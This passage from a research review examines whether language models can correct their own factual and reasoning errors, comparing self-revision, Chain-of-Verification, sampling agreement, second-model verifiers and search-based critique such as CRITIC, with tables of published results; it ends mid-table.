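Zhang ran one round of revision on 29 open models. The tests were BoolQ, GSM8K (school maths problems) and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of stated correlations. Not every model has results on every test, so there are 82 model-test combinations. The medians in the table are calculated from the study's full list of results.

| Test | Models | Accuracy fell | Median change (points) | Largest gain | Largest loss |
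|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | −0.6 | +1.7 | −60.9 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | +0.1 | +25.6 | −12.1 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | +0.1 | +27.6 | −41.2 |

For the typical model, revision made almost no difference. On BoolQ, 12 of the 20 losses were under one point.

The extreme results warrant some suspicion. Devstral 2, the model with the largest loss on BoolQ, fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Rereading its answers probably did not make the model forget that much. The scoring counts an answer with no readable yes or no as wrong, so the model may have stopped following the required format, or it may have reversed most of its answers.

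Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gain on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0%. This model can solve most such problems when it writes out its working, so the second pass may mainly have made up for a poor first one. Even with this gain, revision made 44 of the 230 initially correct answers wrong.

BoolQ is a reading-comprehension test that pairs each question with a passage. Zhang does not print the first prompt, but the neutral revision prompt refers to "the passage", so the models were almost certainly given it. BoolQ therefore tests agreement with a text, and most models lost accuracy even though they could reread the passage. The study does not test models' recall of facts from memory.

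Zhang also compared five revision prompts on BoolQ, using 11 models and keeping each model's first answers the same across prompts. The neutral prompt asked the model to double-check and to change its answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pushed the model harder to keep its answer, and two pushed it to switch if its reasoning had any plausible weakness. Average accuracy fell with all five prompts, but least with the neutral one. Stronger encouragement to switch led to more additional errors than additional corrections. The study gives no margins of error for this comparison, so small differences between the prompts may not mean much.

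Revision can fix some answers and spoil others, so one remedy is to revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to decide whether to keep the first answer or revise it. A gate uses signals from that answer, such as how confident the model was in "yes" over "no" and whether the answer had the right format. Training a gate requires questions with known answers.

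On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised all of them and 86.0% with a gate. This was the best case, and the median gain from a gate on BoolQ was about half a point over the first answers. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with a gate it stayed at 56.1%.

Zhang calls the gate results "exploratory" because the surviving records do not show, for every gate, that it was tested on different questions from those used to build it. A gate tested on the questions used to build it will look better than it is. In another part of the study, a program chose between keeping all the first answers, revising them all and using the gate. Its choice still did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 cases.

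### Logic puzzles and expert questions

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They tested five models on logic puzzles, reasoning problems, expert questions and word games, and found that self-correction improved the models' average results on every benchmark.

Their logic puzzles are formulas made of many short clauses, and the model must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. The expert questions are 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. The recovery and harm rates below are calculated from the published shares of repaired and spoiled answers.

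| Model | Puzzles: recovery | Puzzles: harm | Puzzles: change (points) | Expert questions: recovery | Expert questions: harm | Expert questions: change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | +30.3 | 10% | 63% | +3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | +17.9 | 12% | 77% | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | +14.1 | 17% | 63% | +6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | +22.2 | 19% | 52% | +7.0 |
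| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | +3.0 | 16% | 27% | +1.2 |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the expert questions.)

On the puzzles, where a model can check its own work, the models corrected at least half of their errors and changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. Part of the gain may come from the prompt, since only the revision prompt told the model to go through the clauses one by one. That instruction adds no facts, but the word-list task showed that a clearer instruction can considerably improve the first attempt.

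On the expert questions, all five models became more accurate, even though the four weaker ones abandoned more than half of their right answers. Those four had few right answers to lose because they started at between 9.5% and 16.5% accuracy. A model that started at 50% with DeepSeek's recovery and harm rates would lose about 23 percentage points. The gains are therefore poor evidence that the models could recognise their errors, and would probably not carry over to questions that a model usually gets right.

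Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the five models, corrected wrong answers on 10.56% of all questions and spoiled right answers on 9.32%. These percentages fit 17 corrections and 15 spoiled answers among 161 questions, a net gain of two. The study left out questions that got no response.

Stav and colleagues also examined the 23 kinds of problem in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated how much reasoning each kind required and how easy its answers were to verify. The average gain from self-correction had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of verification and 0.54 with reasoning required (1 would mean identical rankings). Self-correction raised scores by 16.2 points on puzzles about who lives in which house. It lowered them by 2.5 points on questions about sport, which are among the tasks closest to factual knowledge, and by 4.3 points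 on film recommendations.

This is only a correlation over 23 tasks, and it was much weaker for some models than for others (0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro). The house puzzles, which gained most, were also harder than average to verify, so a second round of reasoning seems to help by itself. The study did not test long answers such as essays or summaries, so it offers no direct evidence on whether a model can correct errors in a biography it has just written.

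### Why recalled facts are a hard case

A model can check its answer to a logic puzzle against the conditions in the question, but it can check a recalled fact only against the memory that produced it. If it has learned that an actor was born in 1962 when the right year is 1964, it will draw on the same mistaken association when asked to verify 1962, and the answer will look fine. If it has learned nothing about the actor's birth, a second attempt is another guess.

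Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Mind the Gap* using Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions. They had each model write 128 answers to every question and judge each answer "correct" or "incorrect". They then kept the answers the model was most confident in. If the judgements were at all informative, the selected answers should have been more accurate than the rest.

The models' judgements of their own answers were barely informative. Qwen2-72B got 41.5% right before it used its judgements to select answers, and selection added only 0.3 points. Two smaller models in the same family gained at most 0.8 points. On small Sudoku puzzles, by contrast, selection raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.8% to about 26%. Developers who train a model on answers it has approved also need its judgements to be informative.

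Other evidence counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which a model either knows a fact or does not. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease. They regularly tested whether each model could state the fact and whether it could verify it by telling a right answer from a wrong one. The models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. A model can therefore go through a stage in which it recognises a fact that it cannot state.

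The same gap exists in large commercial models. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When the question included a score, the model accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If these rates also held for its own answers, then out of 100 answers, 50 of them right, it would accept 40 right ones and 6 wrong ones. Withholding the answers it rejected would raise precision from 50% to 87%, but ten right answers would be lost.

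That would be very useful, but there are two reasons to expect less. First, Davidson and colleagues did not test self-correction. They made the wrong scores by altering the right ones, whereas a model's own wrong answers are the ones it found most likely, so it should find them harder to reject. Second, a model that rejects a score would still have to recall the right one, which it has already failed to do. Self-critique might therefore be more useful for identifying when a model should say "I don't know" than for correcting its facts.

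Self-critique is also difficult when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on an updated answer, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct, so they would wrongly confirm an outdated statement if used to check it.

How much a second attempt can help depends on why the first one failed. Sometimes the right answer is already among the model's top candidates. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that Llama-3-8B's top answer was right for only 17.2% of questions about facts in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, but that the right answer was among its top five for 57.9%. A model might name Seattle as the capital of Washington State while also giving Olympia a high probability. A critic that could pick out the right candidate would correct many errors. But the model itself ranks a wrong candidate first, and the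 results of Song and colleagues suggest that asking it to judge the candidates changes little.

In other cases the model contains the answer in some sense but never generates it. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions for which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong one yet did not produce it in 1,000 attempts. Asking the model to reconsider would rarely help on these questions, although it would pick out the right answer if a search engine or another model supplied it.

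Reasoning before answering can help a model recall some facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has stored from facts that it has not, and finds that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts, compared with 5–15% of the others. A critique might work in the same way, by giving the model more text in which to recall the answer. But current reasoning models already reason before their first answer, so a critique may add little. Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 did not meaningfully change how often they recalled a fact.

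The argument from shared memory would be seriously weakened if a strong model, answering from memory and starting from a good prompt, corrected enough of its own errors to pass the break-even point and also beat the same model given an equal number of fresh attempts. A more direct test would be to show the model its own wrong answers, mixed with its right ones, and count how many it rejected.

The tests closest to this are small or old. Huang and colleagues found no sign of a gain on 100 HotpotQA questions, and Kamoi and colleagues also list CRITIC without its search engine as a failure on questions of this kind. The models in these tests date from 2023 or earlier. A large test of recall with current models could still overturn the conclusion, particularly if it let the model withdraw an answer as well as replace it.

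## Fresh contexts, repeated samples and second models

Self-critique has two weaknesses. The model checks a fact against the same memory that produced it, and it does so with its own answer in view. A language model tends to continue text consistently, so a false claim in the draft makes further text supporting it more likely. This second effect, called anchoring, can easily be reduced by having the model check the claim in a fresh context, a new session without the draft. The shared memory is harder to fix. Comparing many answers from one model may expose some of its errors, and a second model may expose more, but neither method adds any evidence.

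### Mistakes that a model recognises when asked separately

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that anchoring can be very strong. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then explained their answer. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on only 17%.

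Each wrong answer came with a false claim to support it. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745 (which is 9685). It also wrote that John P. Hale, a senator for New Hampshire, had attended the University of Pennsylvania. In a new session, it correctly replied that 13 is not a factor of 9677 and that Hale went to Bowdoin College. When shown their own false claims in separate sessions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT rejected 67%. For the claims they rejected, the models had the knowledge they needed, but answering "yes" or "no" first led them to invent support for that answer.

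These rates cover only false claims, so they do not show how often the models would have rejected true ones. Two of the three kinds of question test calculation more than factual memory. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to reason step by step before answering, the models made no errors on the senator questions and far fewer on the others. Current reasoning models do this by default, so an opening "yes" or "no" probably causes them less trouble. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim of this kind, because an early mistake in the reasoning can have the same effect.

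### Chain-of-Verification

If a model can recognise its errors when asked about them separately, a program can do the asking. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model work in four steps:

1. It drafts an answer, such as a list of politicians born in New York.
2. It writes questions that would check the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
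3. It answers these questions (Chicago, in her case).
4. It rewrites the draft in the light of the answers.

The same model does all four steps without a search engine. The team compared several versions of the third step. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in a single pass, with the draft in view. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions together without seeing the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in its own context. A final version adds a step in which the model compares each answer with the draft and notes any conflict before it rewrites.

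The table shows results for Llama 65B, an early open model from Meta. The lists answer 56 questions about people of a given profession born in a given city. An automatic checker scored the biographies with the FActScore method, and the last two columns are calculated from its averages.

| Version | Lists: precision | Biographies: precision | Claims per biography | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
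| First draft | 17% | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 29% | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Two-step | 36% | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Factored | 32% | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored, with comparison | n/a | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The final version, which added a comparison step, more than halved the number of false claims per biography and lost only about half a correct claim on average. Hiding the draft accounts for a small part of this improvement, since the factored version was only 2.9 points more precise than the joint one, while the comparison step added another 7.7 points. So the model often answered a checking question correctly but did not use the answer until a separate step checked for conflicts with the draft.

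The two-step version cut more from the lists, from an average of 3.5 names (0.6 correct) in the first draft to 1.1 names (0.4 correct). It removed about three quarters of the wrong names and a third of the right ones. On a third test, with questions such as who invented the printing press and when, the factored version raised precision from 40% to 50% and recall from 38% to 46%, so the method can also add correct answers.

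This looks like successful self-correction from memory, which is rare. It works partly because the checking questions are easier than the original one, as Kamoi and colleagues noted. Only about 17% of the names in the first lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. A birth date in a biography can't be checked with an easier question, because the checking question has to ask for the same date again.

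The wording of the questions matters too. On lists drawn from Wikipedia categories, the factored version reached 22% precision with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the statement in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. In the snowballing tests, however, it still rejected most of its own false claims.

The comparison with the first draft is not entirely fair. Llama 65B was not trained to follow instructions and relied on worked examples in the prompt. For Chain-of-Verification, these examples also included checking questions and corrected answers. The team did not test whether the same number of fresh attempts without checking questions would have done as well.

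The method also depends on what the model knows. Llama with Chain-of-Verification scored higher on the biographies than PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, but PerplexityAI was better on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the method may confirm wrong answers in fields such as engineering, where the work depends on detailed and often updated information.

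### Agreement between samples

Another approach is to ask the original question many times. A model that has often read about Lionel Messi will call him a footballer every time, but it may give an obscure John Smith a different profession in each answer. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this to detect false statements. For each sentence *i* of an answer, a language model reads *N* other answers to the same prompt and judges whether each one supports the sentence. The score is the average:

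$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

Here *x* is 0 if answer *n* supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the judge gives no clear verdict. A score near 1 suggests that the model made the sentence up.

The SelfCheckGPT paper tested its method on 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people, with 20 extra samples for each. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the sentences. A detector that flagged sentences at random would therefore score about 73 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a common measure of detection. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, while detectors based on the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to its own words scored at most 87.5. SelfCheckGPT's scores also ranked whole passages well, with a correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings.

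The method misses any error that the model repeats. If all 20 samples give the same wrong birth year, the sentence gets a score of 0, the best possible. The method can also penalise true statements. If a correct but minor detail appears in only three of the 20 samples, its score is 0.85, because the judge scores a missing detail much like a contradicted one.

Manakul and colleagues measured roughly how much the lack of evidence weakened the method by replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. The score for detecting sentences with errors barely changed (from 93.4 to 93.6), but the correlation for whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The score for finding wholly invented sentences in passages that were otherwise at least partly sound rose from 53 to 65. Samples therefore worked very well on GPT-3, which made errors in most of its sentences. A better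 model invents less, so errors that recur across samples probably make up a larger share of those that remain.

SelfCheckGPT gives each sentence a score, not a critique, so a reviser can use it only to find which sentences to look at. It also takes a lot of compute, because it requires generating 20 more answers and judging every sentence against each of them.

### Leaving out doubtful claims

Training can teach a model to estimate its confidence within a single answer, so it doesn't need to generate extra samples. Two methods from 2026 do this for long answers and leave out low-confidence claims.

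Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to list its claims before writing an answer and give each a confidence between 0 and 1. The model then drops every claim below a threshold and writes the answer from the rest. To teach it realistic confidences, they checked its claims against retrieved evidence and had a larger model assign high confidence to supported claims and almost none to unsupported ones. The original and corrected lists formed a preference pair with the same claims, so the model could learn only from the difference in confidence.

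A later stage of training rewarded accuracy. If *zₖ* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the reward for an acceptable list of *K* claims is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (z_k - 0.6)$$

The reward is +0.4 for a true claim and −0.6 for a false one, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true. This stage did not adjust the confidences directly. When Liu and Wang trained for accuracy and confidence together, the two goals conflicted, because a model can get more reward by being confident about everything.

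The new method raised the share of correct claims from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies and from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact, a set of questions on many topics. A model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward reached 47.1% on biographies and 79.4% on LongFact. On a test of coverage, the new method stayed close to the original model.

The confidences are still not very informative. If we pick one true and one false claim at random, the trained model gives the true one the higher confidence about 67% of the time on LongFact, compared with 59% before training and 50% for guessing. On biographies this figure fell from 69% to 68%, even though accuracy rose by 20 points. The gain there must come from how the model selects and uses its claims, not from an improved ability to distinguish true claims from false ones.

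In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The model marks each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and bases the answer on the reliable steps. For training, they looked up the claims in each step with a search engine and marked the step as reliable if the results supported enough of them. GPT-5 then removed or softened the parts of the answer that came from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this editing raised precision from 68% to 80%. Some models then received further training from a stronger model that also marked its steps and based its answers on the reliable ones.

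The scores below combine precision with the number of correct claims.

| Model | Method | Average of five tests | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No extra training | 65.6 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained to refuse when unsure | 30.2 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning for factuality | 65.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reliability marks | 69.1 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reliability marks and a stronger teacher | 70.6 | 49.6 |
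| Llama-3.1-8B | No extra training | 61.5 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained to refuse when unsure | 24.2 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning for factuality | 68.0 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reliability marks | 71.8 | 61.1 |

Refusing whole questions did badly because it discards all the model's reliable information about a subject along with the doubtful parts. The marks allow the model to keep the parts in which it has fairly high confidence.

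Neither method uses a search engine at answer time, but both used retrieved evidence to label the training data. This outside information may help with errors that sampling would miss. For example, a model could learn that its dates for little-known people are often wrong, even when it gives the same date every time, but this training would not give it the right date. Luo and colleagues' results may also be misleading, because the same automatic checker labelled the training data and evaluated the model. The model may have learned to avoid claims that this checker tends to reject, whether or not they are false.

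### Verifiers from the same family and from other families

A second model's knowledge differs at least partly from the first's. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used 37 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families to test how much this helps. A verifier read a question and a proposed answer, reasoned about them and declared the answer correct or incorrect. The answers came from the verifier itself, from other models in its family and from models in other families. The nine benchmarks included logic puzzles, mathematics and multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge.

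Their measure of success assumes a simple procedure in which the first model keeps answering until the verifier accepts. The final answers are then as accurate as the answers that the verifier accepts, so the gain is the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts:

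$$\text{gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f} - a$$

Suppose the first model is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers. If the verifier also accepts 60% of the wrong ones, 69% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 9 percentage points. If it accepts only 30% of the wrong ones, the gain is 22 points. If it accepts 90% of both, there is no gain. A verifier can be accurate and still be useless, since one that approves every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time is itself 90% accurate but rejects none of the wrong answers.

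Verifiers helped most with answers from other model families, less with answers from their own family, and least with their own answers. The difference was largest for the strong reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

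One reason may be that these models already check their work as they write, which leaves fewer errors for a further check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Lu and colleagues also found that a verifier accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled its own. This is a correlation, and models from different families differ in knowledge as well as style.

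As with self-critique, checking helped most in mathematics and logic and less on questions that test knowledge. So although a verifier from another model family is a better choice than the model itself, the choice matters least for factual errors.

### A preference for one's own errors

A model might approve its own wrong answers because they are its own, or because it approves most answers. To separate these explanations, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small open models judge one another's mistakes as well as their own. The models answered questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows, and then judged whether the answers were correct. On average, they accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

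Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written them. After allowing for differences in how readily models accept answers and how convincing the errors are, all six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. For a model that accepted half of other models' errors, those ratios would mean accepting about 70% and 90% of comparable errors of its own.

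The most likely reason for this is that whatever made the model misread the image the first time also made the wrong answer look right the second time. Anchoring on an earlier conversation cannot explain it, because there was no earlier conversation. A general tendency to agree cannot explain it either, because that would apply equally to the other models' errors.

When the models answered the question again without seeing their first attempt, they repeated the same error, or a compatible one, in 79% of cases. Using the second answer to check the first accepted even more wrong answers than asking the models whether the first was correct. Chain-of-Verification did better with a hidden draft because its questions could test a fact in a different way, whereas here the models got the same question about the same image.

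Jin and colleagues made some progress with a method called MirageCheck. The model produces a rival to the answer being checked, finds a visible detail that would distinguish the two, and describes that detail in a fresh context without seeing either answer. The description is then used to choose between them. On average, MirageCheck accepted 40% of wrong answers, compared with 59% for the best alternative. But its success rates on right and wrong answers averaged only 61%, where chance would give 50%.

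The models in this study are small, and medical images are unusually hard for them. In a smaller comparison, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on everyday ones. The 71% is therefore a poor guide to how larger models judge written facts. The preference for one's own errors may well carry over, since it agrees with what Lu and colleagues found on text. However, none of these studies measured it on long factual answers.

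### Errors that models share

An early test of adding a second model as a critic on factual questions found modest gains. In *N-CRITICS* (Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023), Llama-70B answered 400 questions from each of three datasets, then revised its answers using critiques from itself and WizardLM-70B. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 73.2% to 78.0% on TriviaQA, from 48.8% to 50.9% on AmbigNQ and from 41.8% to 43.1% on HotpotQA. The last two gains amount to fewer than ten questions each. Critiques from smaller models did not help and sometimes made the answers worse.

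WizardLM is a version of Llama with further training, so the two critics shared much of their knowledge. Some errors also needed little knowledge to detect. Llama was asked what an advertisement with the model Eva Herzigová and the slogan "hello boys" was selling, and it named Herzigová. Both critics pointed out that this could not be right, and one supplied the correct answer, Wonderbra, from memory. The study does not report how a second attempt without critiques would have done.

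In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment is also small, and nobody can check the records of the Claude reviews because their original output no longer exists.

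How much a second model can add depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions about many subjects. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

| Collection of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
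|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they were from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

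These figures probably overstate how much models have in common. Chance agreement is calculated as if every wrong option were equally attractive, but test writers try to include tempting ones. If the answer key is wrong, two good models may also agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. The study does not test whether the agreement comes from shared training data.

Suppose a model and its critic each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the critic also gets 10 of the model's 20 missed questions wrong. When both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, as on Helm.

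| First model | Second model | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different answer | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same answer | 6 |

The models disagree on 24 questions, and the first model is wrong on 14 of them, so disagreement is a useful warning, but it does not show which model is right. Always adopting the second model's answer would fix ten errors and introduce ten new ones. Answering only when the two agree would raise accuracy from 80% to 92%, but would withhold ten right answers.

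The six shared errors would still go undetected. If the models' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only four questions, and with three wrong options to choose from, they would pick the same wrong answer on one or two of them. A stronger critic does not necessarily avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others against its own answers, it overrated the less accurate ones because it counted the errors they shared with it as correct.

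A fresh context can remove errors that a model makes only to stay consistent with its draft, and more samples or a second model can remove errors specific to one answer or one model. All of these checks can miss a misconception that is common in the training text or a claim that became outdated after both models finished training. Agreement then makes the false claim look better supported than it is, and a critic can correct it reliably only with evidence that the models did not already have.

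## Critique based on retrieved evidence

A critic with a search engine can look up each claim in an answer and base its critique on what it finds, so it can catch errors that several models share. In an early test, the percentage of correct answers was about five points higher when the same checking loop used a search engine than when it didn't. But searching can also introduce errors, because the critic may miss the relevant page or rely on an inaccurate one.

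### Checking one sentence

In the snowballing tests, GPT-4 wrote that John P. Hale, a senator for New Hampshire, had attended the University of Pennsylvania. Suppose that a biography contains a longer version of this error:

> John P. Hale, a senator for New Hampshire and a keen chess player, graduated from the University of Pennsylvania in 1827.

Hale did graduate in 1827, but from Bowdoin College in Maine. The detail about chess is made up for this example. The critic splits the sentence into claims, then searches for evidence on each.

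| Claim | What a search might find | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| John P. Hale was a senator for New Hampshire | Several pages that list him as one | Supported |
| John P. Hale was a keen chess player | Nothing about chess | Unverified |
| John P. Hale graduated from the University of Pennsylvania in 1827 | An article that has him graduating from Bowdoin College in 1827 | Contradicted |

Splitting a sentence into smaller claims can change its meaning. If the critic splits the last claim again, into one about the college and one about the year, the article supports the year but no longer strictly contradicts the college, since some people have degrees from two universities. Splitting can also hide an error or create one. "Hale turned against slavery after he left the Senate" is false because he already opposed slavery when he entered it, but "Hale opposed slavery" and "Hale left the Senate" are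 both true. "One biographer wrongly sent Hale to Pennsylvania" may be true, but it becomes false if the critic keeps only the part about Pennsylvania.

Next, the critic writes a search query. The query "John P. Hale University of Pennsylvania" tends to return pages that contain both names, perhaps including one about a different John Hale who studied there. "Where did John P. Hale go to college?" is safer because it does not assume the answer. The search engine then returns some pages, and the critic may read only short extracts from them. If the extract from the right article ends before the part about Hale's education, the critic misses the evidence even though the search returned the article.

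The critic then compares each claim with the extracts, but it may rely on its own memory instead, as models often did in Peisakhovsky and colleagues' tests on summaries. In a web search, the critic would then accept a false claim that matched its memory. It may also treat missing evidence as a contradiction. For example, it may reject the claim that a senator plays chess because the extracts don't mention it, although most pages about him would not mention chess even if he played every day.

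A good critique of the sentence would name the article, point out that it gives Bowdoin College, and propose changing the college while keeping the year. It would separately note that the critic found no source for the chess. A reader can then check the article. The reviser, which makes the edit, may ignore the critique or change too much. Even a careful edit to this sentence leaves the biography inconsistent if it goes on to describe Hale's student days in Philadelphia.

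### RARR and CRITIC

In RARR, which Gao, Dai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a language model wrote questions about a finished text, searched the web for each question and checked whether the results agreed with the text. It edited the text only where they disagreed. The team measured how well the sources supported the edited text and how much of the original text remained, since a model could otherwise score well by writing something entirely different.

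In *CRITIC*, the same model writes an answer, searches for evidence, critiques the answer and revises it. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) tested this method on short factual questions. The model first reasoned its way to an answer from memory. It then sent queries to Google while assessing whether the answer was plausible and true. For each query, it received at most 400 characters from the top page. It could revise up to three times, and stopped early if the answer no longer changed.

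The team also ran the loop with the same prompt but no search engine, so the model had to write the "search results" itself. Comparing the two runs separates the effect of evidence from the effect of checking the answer again. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer, on 500 questions from each test.

| Model and test | First answer | After the loop, no search | After the loop, with search | Difference made by search |
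|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, AmbigNQ | 44.2 | 42.0 | 50.0 | +8.0 |
| InstructGPT, TriviaQA | 67.4 | 67.3 | 72.7 | +5.4 |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | 33.7 | 34.9 | 38.7 | +3.8 |
| ChatGPT, AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | +6.8 |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | +1.6 |
| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | +7.2 |

Search helped in all six cases, by an average of 5.7 points for InstructGPT and 5.2 for ChatGPT. Without it, the loop lowered InstructGPT's accuracy by 0.4 points on average and raised ChatGPT's by 1.5. The smallest difference, 1.6 points, amounts to only eight questions and could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is hard to explain unless the evidence helped.

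The comparison may be slightly unfair to self-critique, because making a model invent search results could lead it into errors that simply asking it to reconsider would not. Gou and colleagues also sampled ten answers per question from each model and took the most common one. For ChatGPT, this gave 52.6% on AmbigNQ, 75.4% on TriviaQA and 35.8% on HotpotQA. Voting did as well as search on TriviaQA, presumably because ChatGPT could already answer many of the questions unaided, but search was clearly better on the other two tests.

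### Right answers spoiled by a search

The study also makes it possible to estimate how often the loop did damage. In a separate run, Gou and colleagues used the answer key so that the model revised only wrong answers. ChatGPT then reached 69.6% on AmbigNQ, 80.9% on TriviaQA and 44.3% on HotpotQA. The improvement over its first answers gives the recovery rate. The ordinary run, in which the model could revise everything, did worse, and the shortfall gives an upper limit on the harm rate. (It is an upper limit because the ordinary run may also have corrected some answers and then spoiled them again.)

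The last column gives the break-even accuracy for ChatGPT with search, which is the recovery rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

| Test | Recovery rate | Harm rate, at most | Break-even accuracy, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 37% | 15% | 72% |
| TriviaQA | 30% | 8% | 79% |
| HotpotQA | 17% | 12% | 58% |

ChatGPT's accuracy started below the break-even point on every test, so it rose. With the same rates, a model that started at 90% on TriviaQA would lose accuracy. Some of the harm may come from the scoring, since a correct revised answer can fail to match the reference if it is worded differently.

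### Searching before the answer or after it

The standard of Kamoi and colleagues would require a critic with a search engine to outperform a generator with one. Gou and colleagues included such a generator, which used ReAct, a method where the model alternates between reasoning and searching before it answers. They also ran CRITIC on the ReAct answers.

| Model and test | Searched before answering (ReAct) | ReAct answer, then CRITIC | Answer from memory, then CRITIC |
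|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, AmbigNQ | 47.6 | 51.4 | 50.0 |
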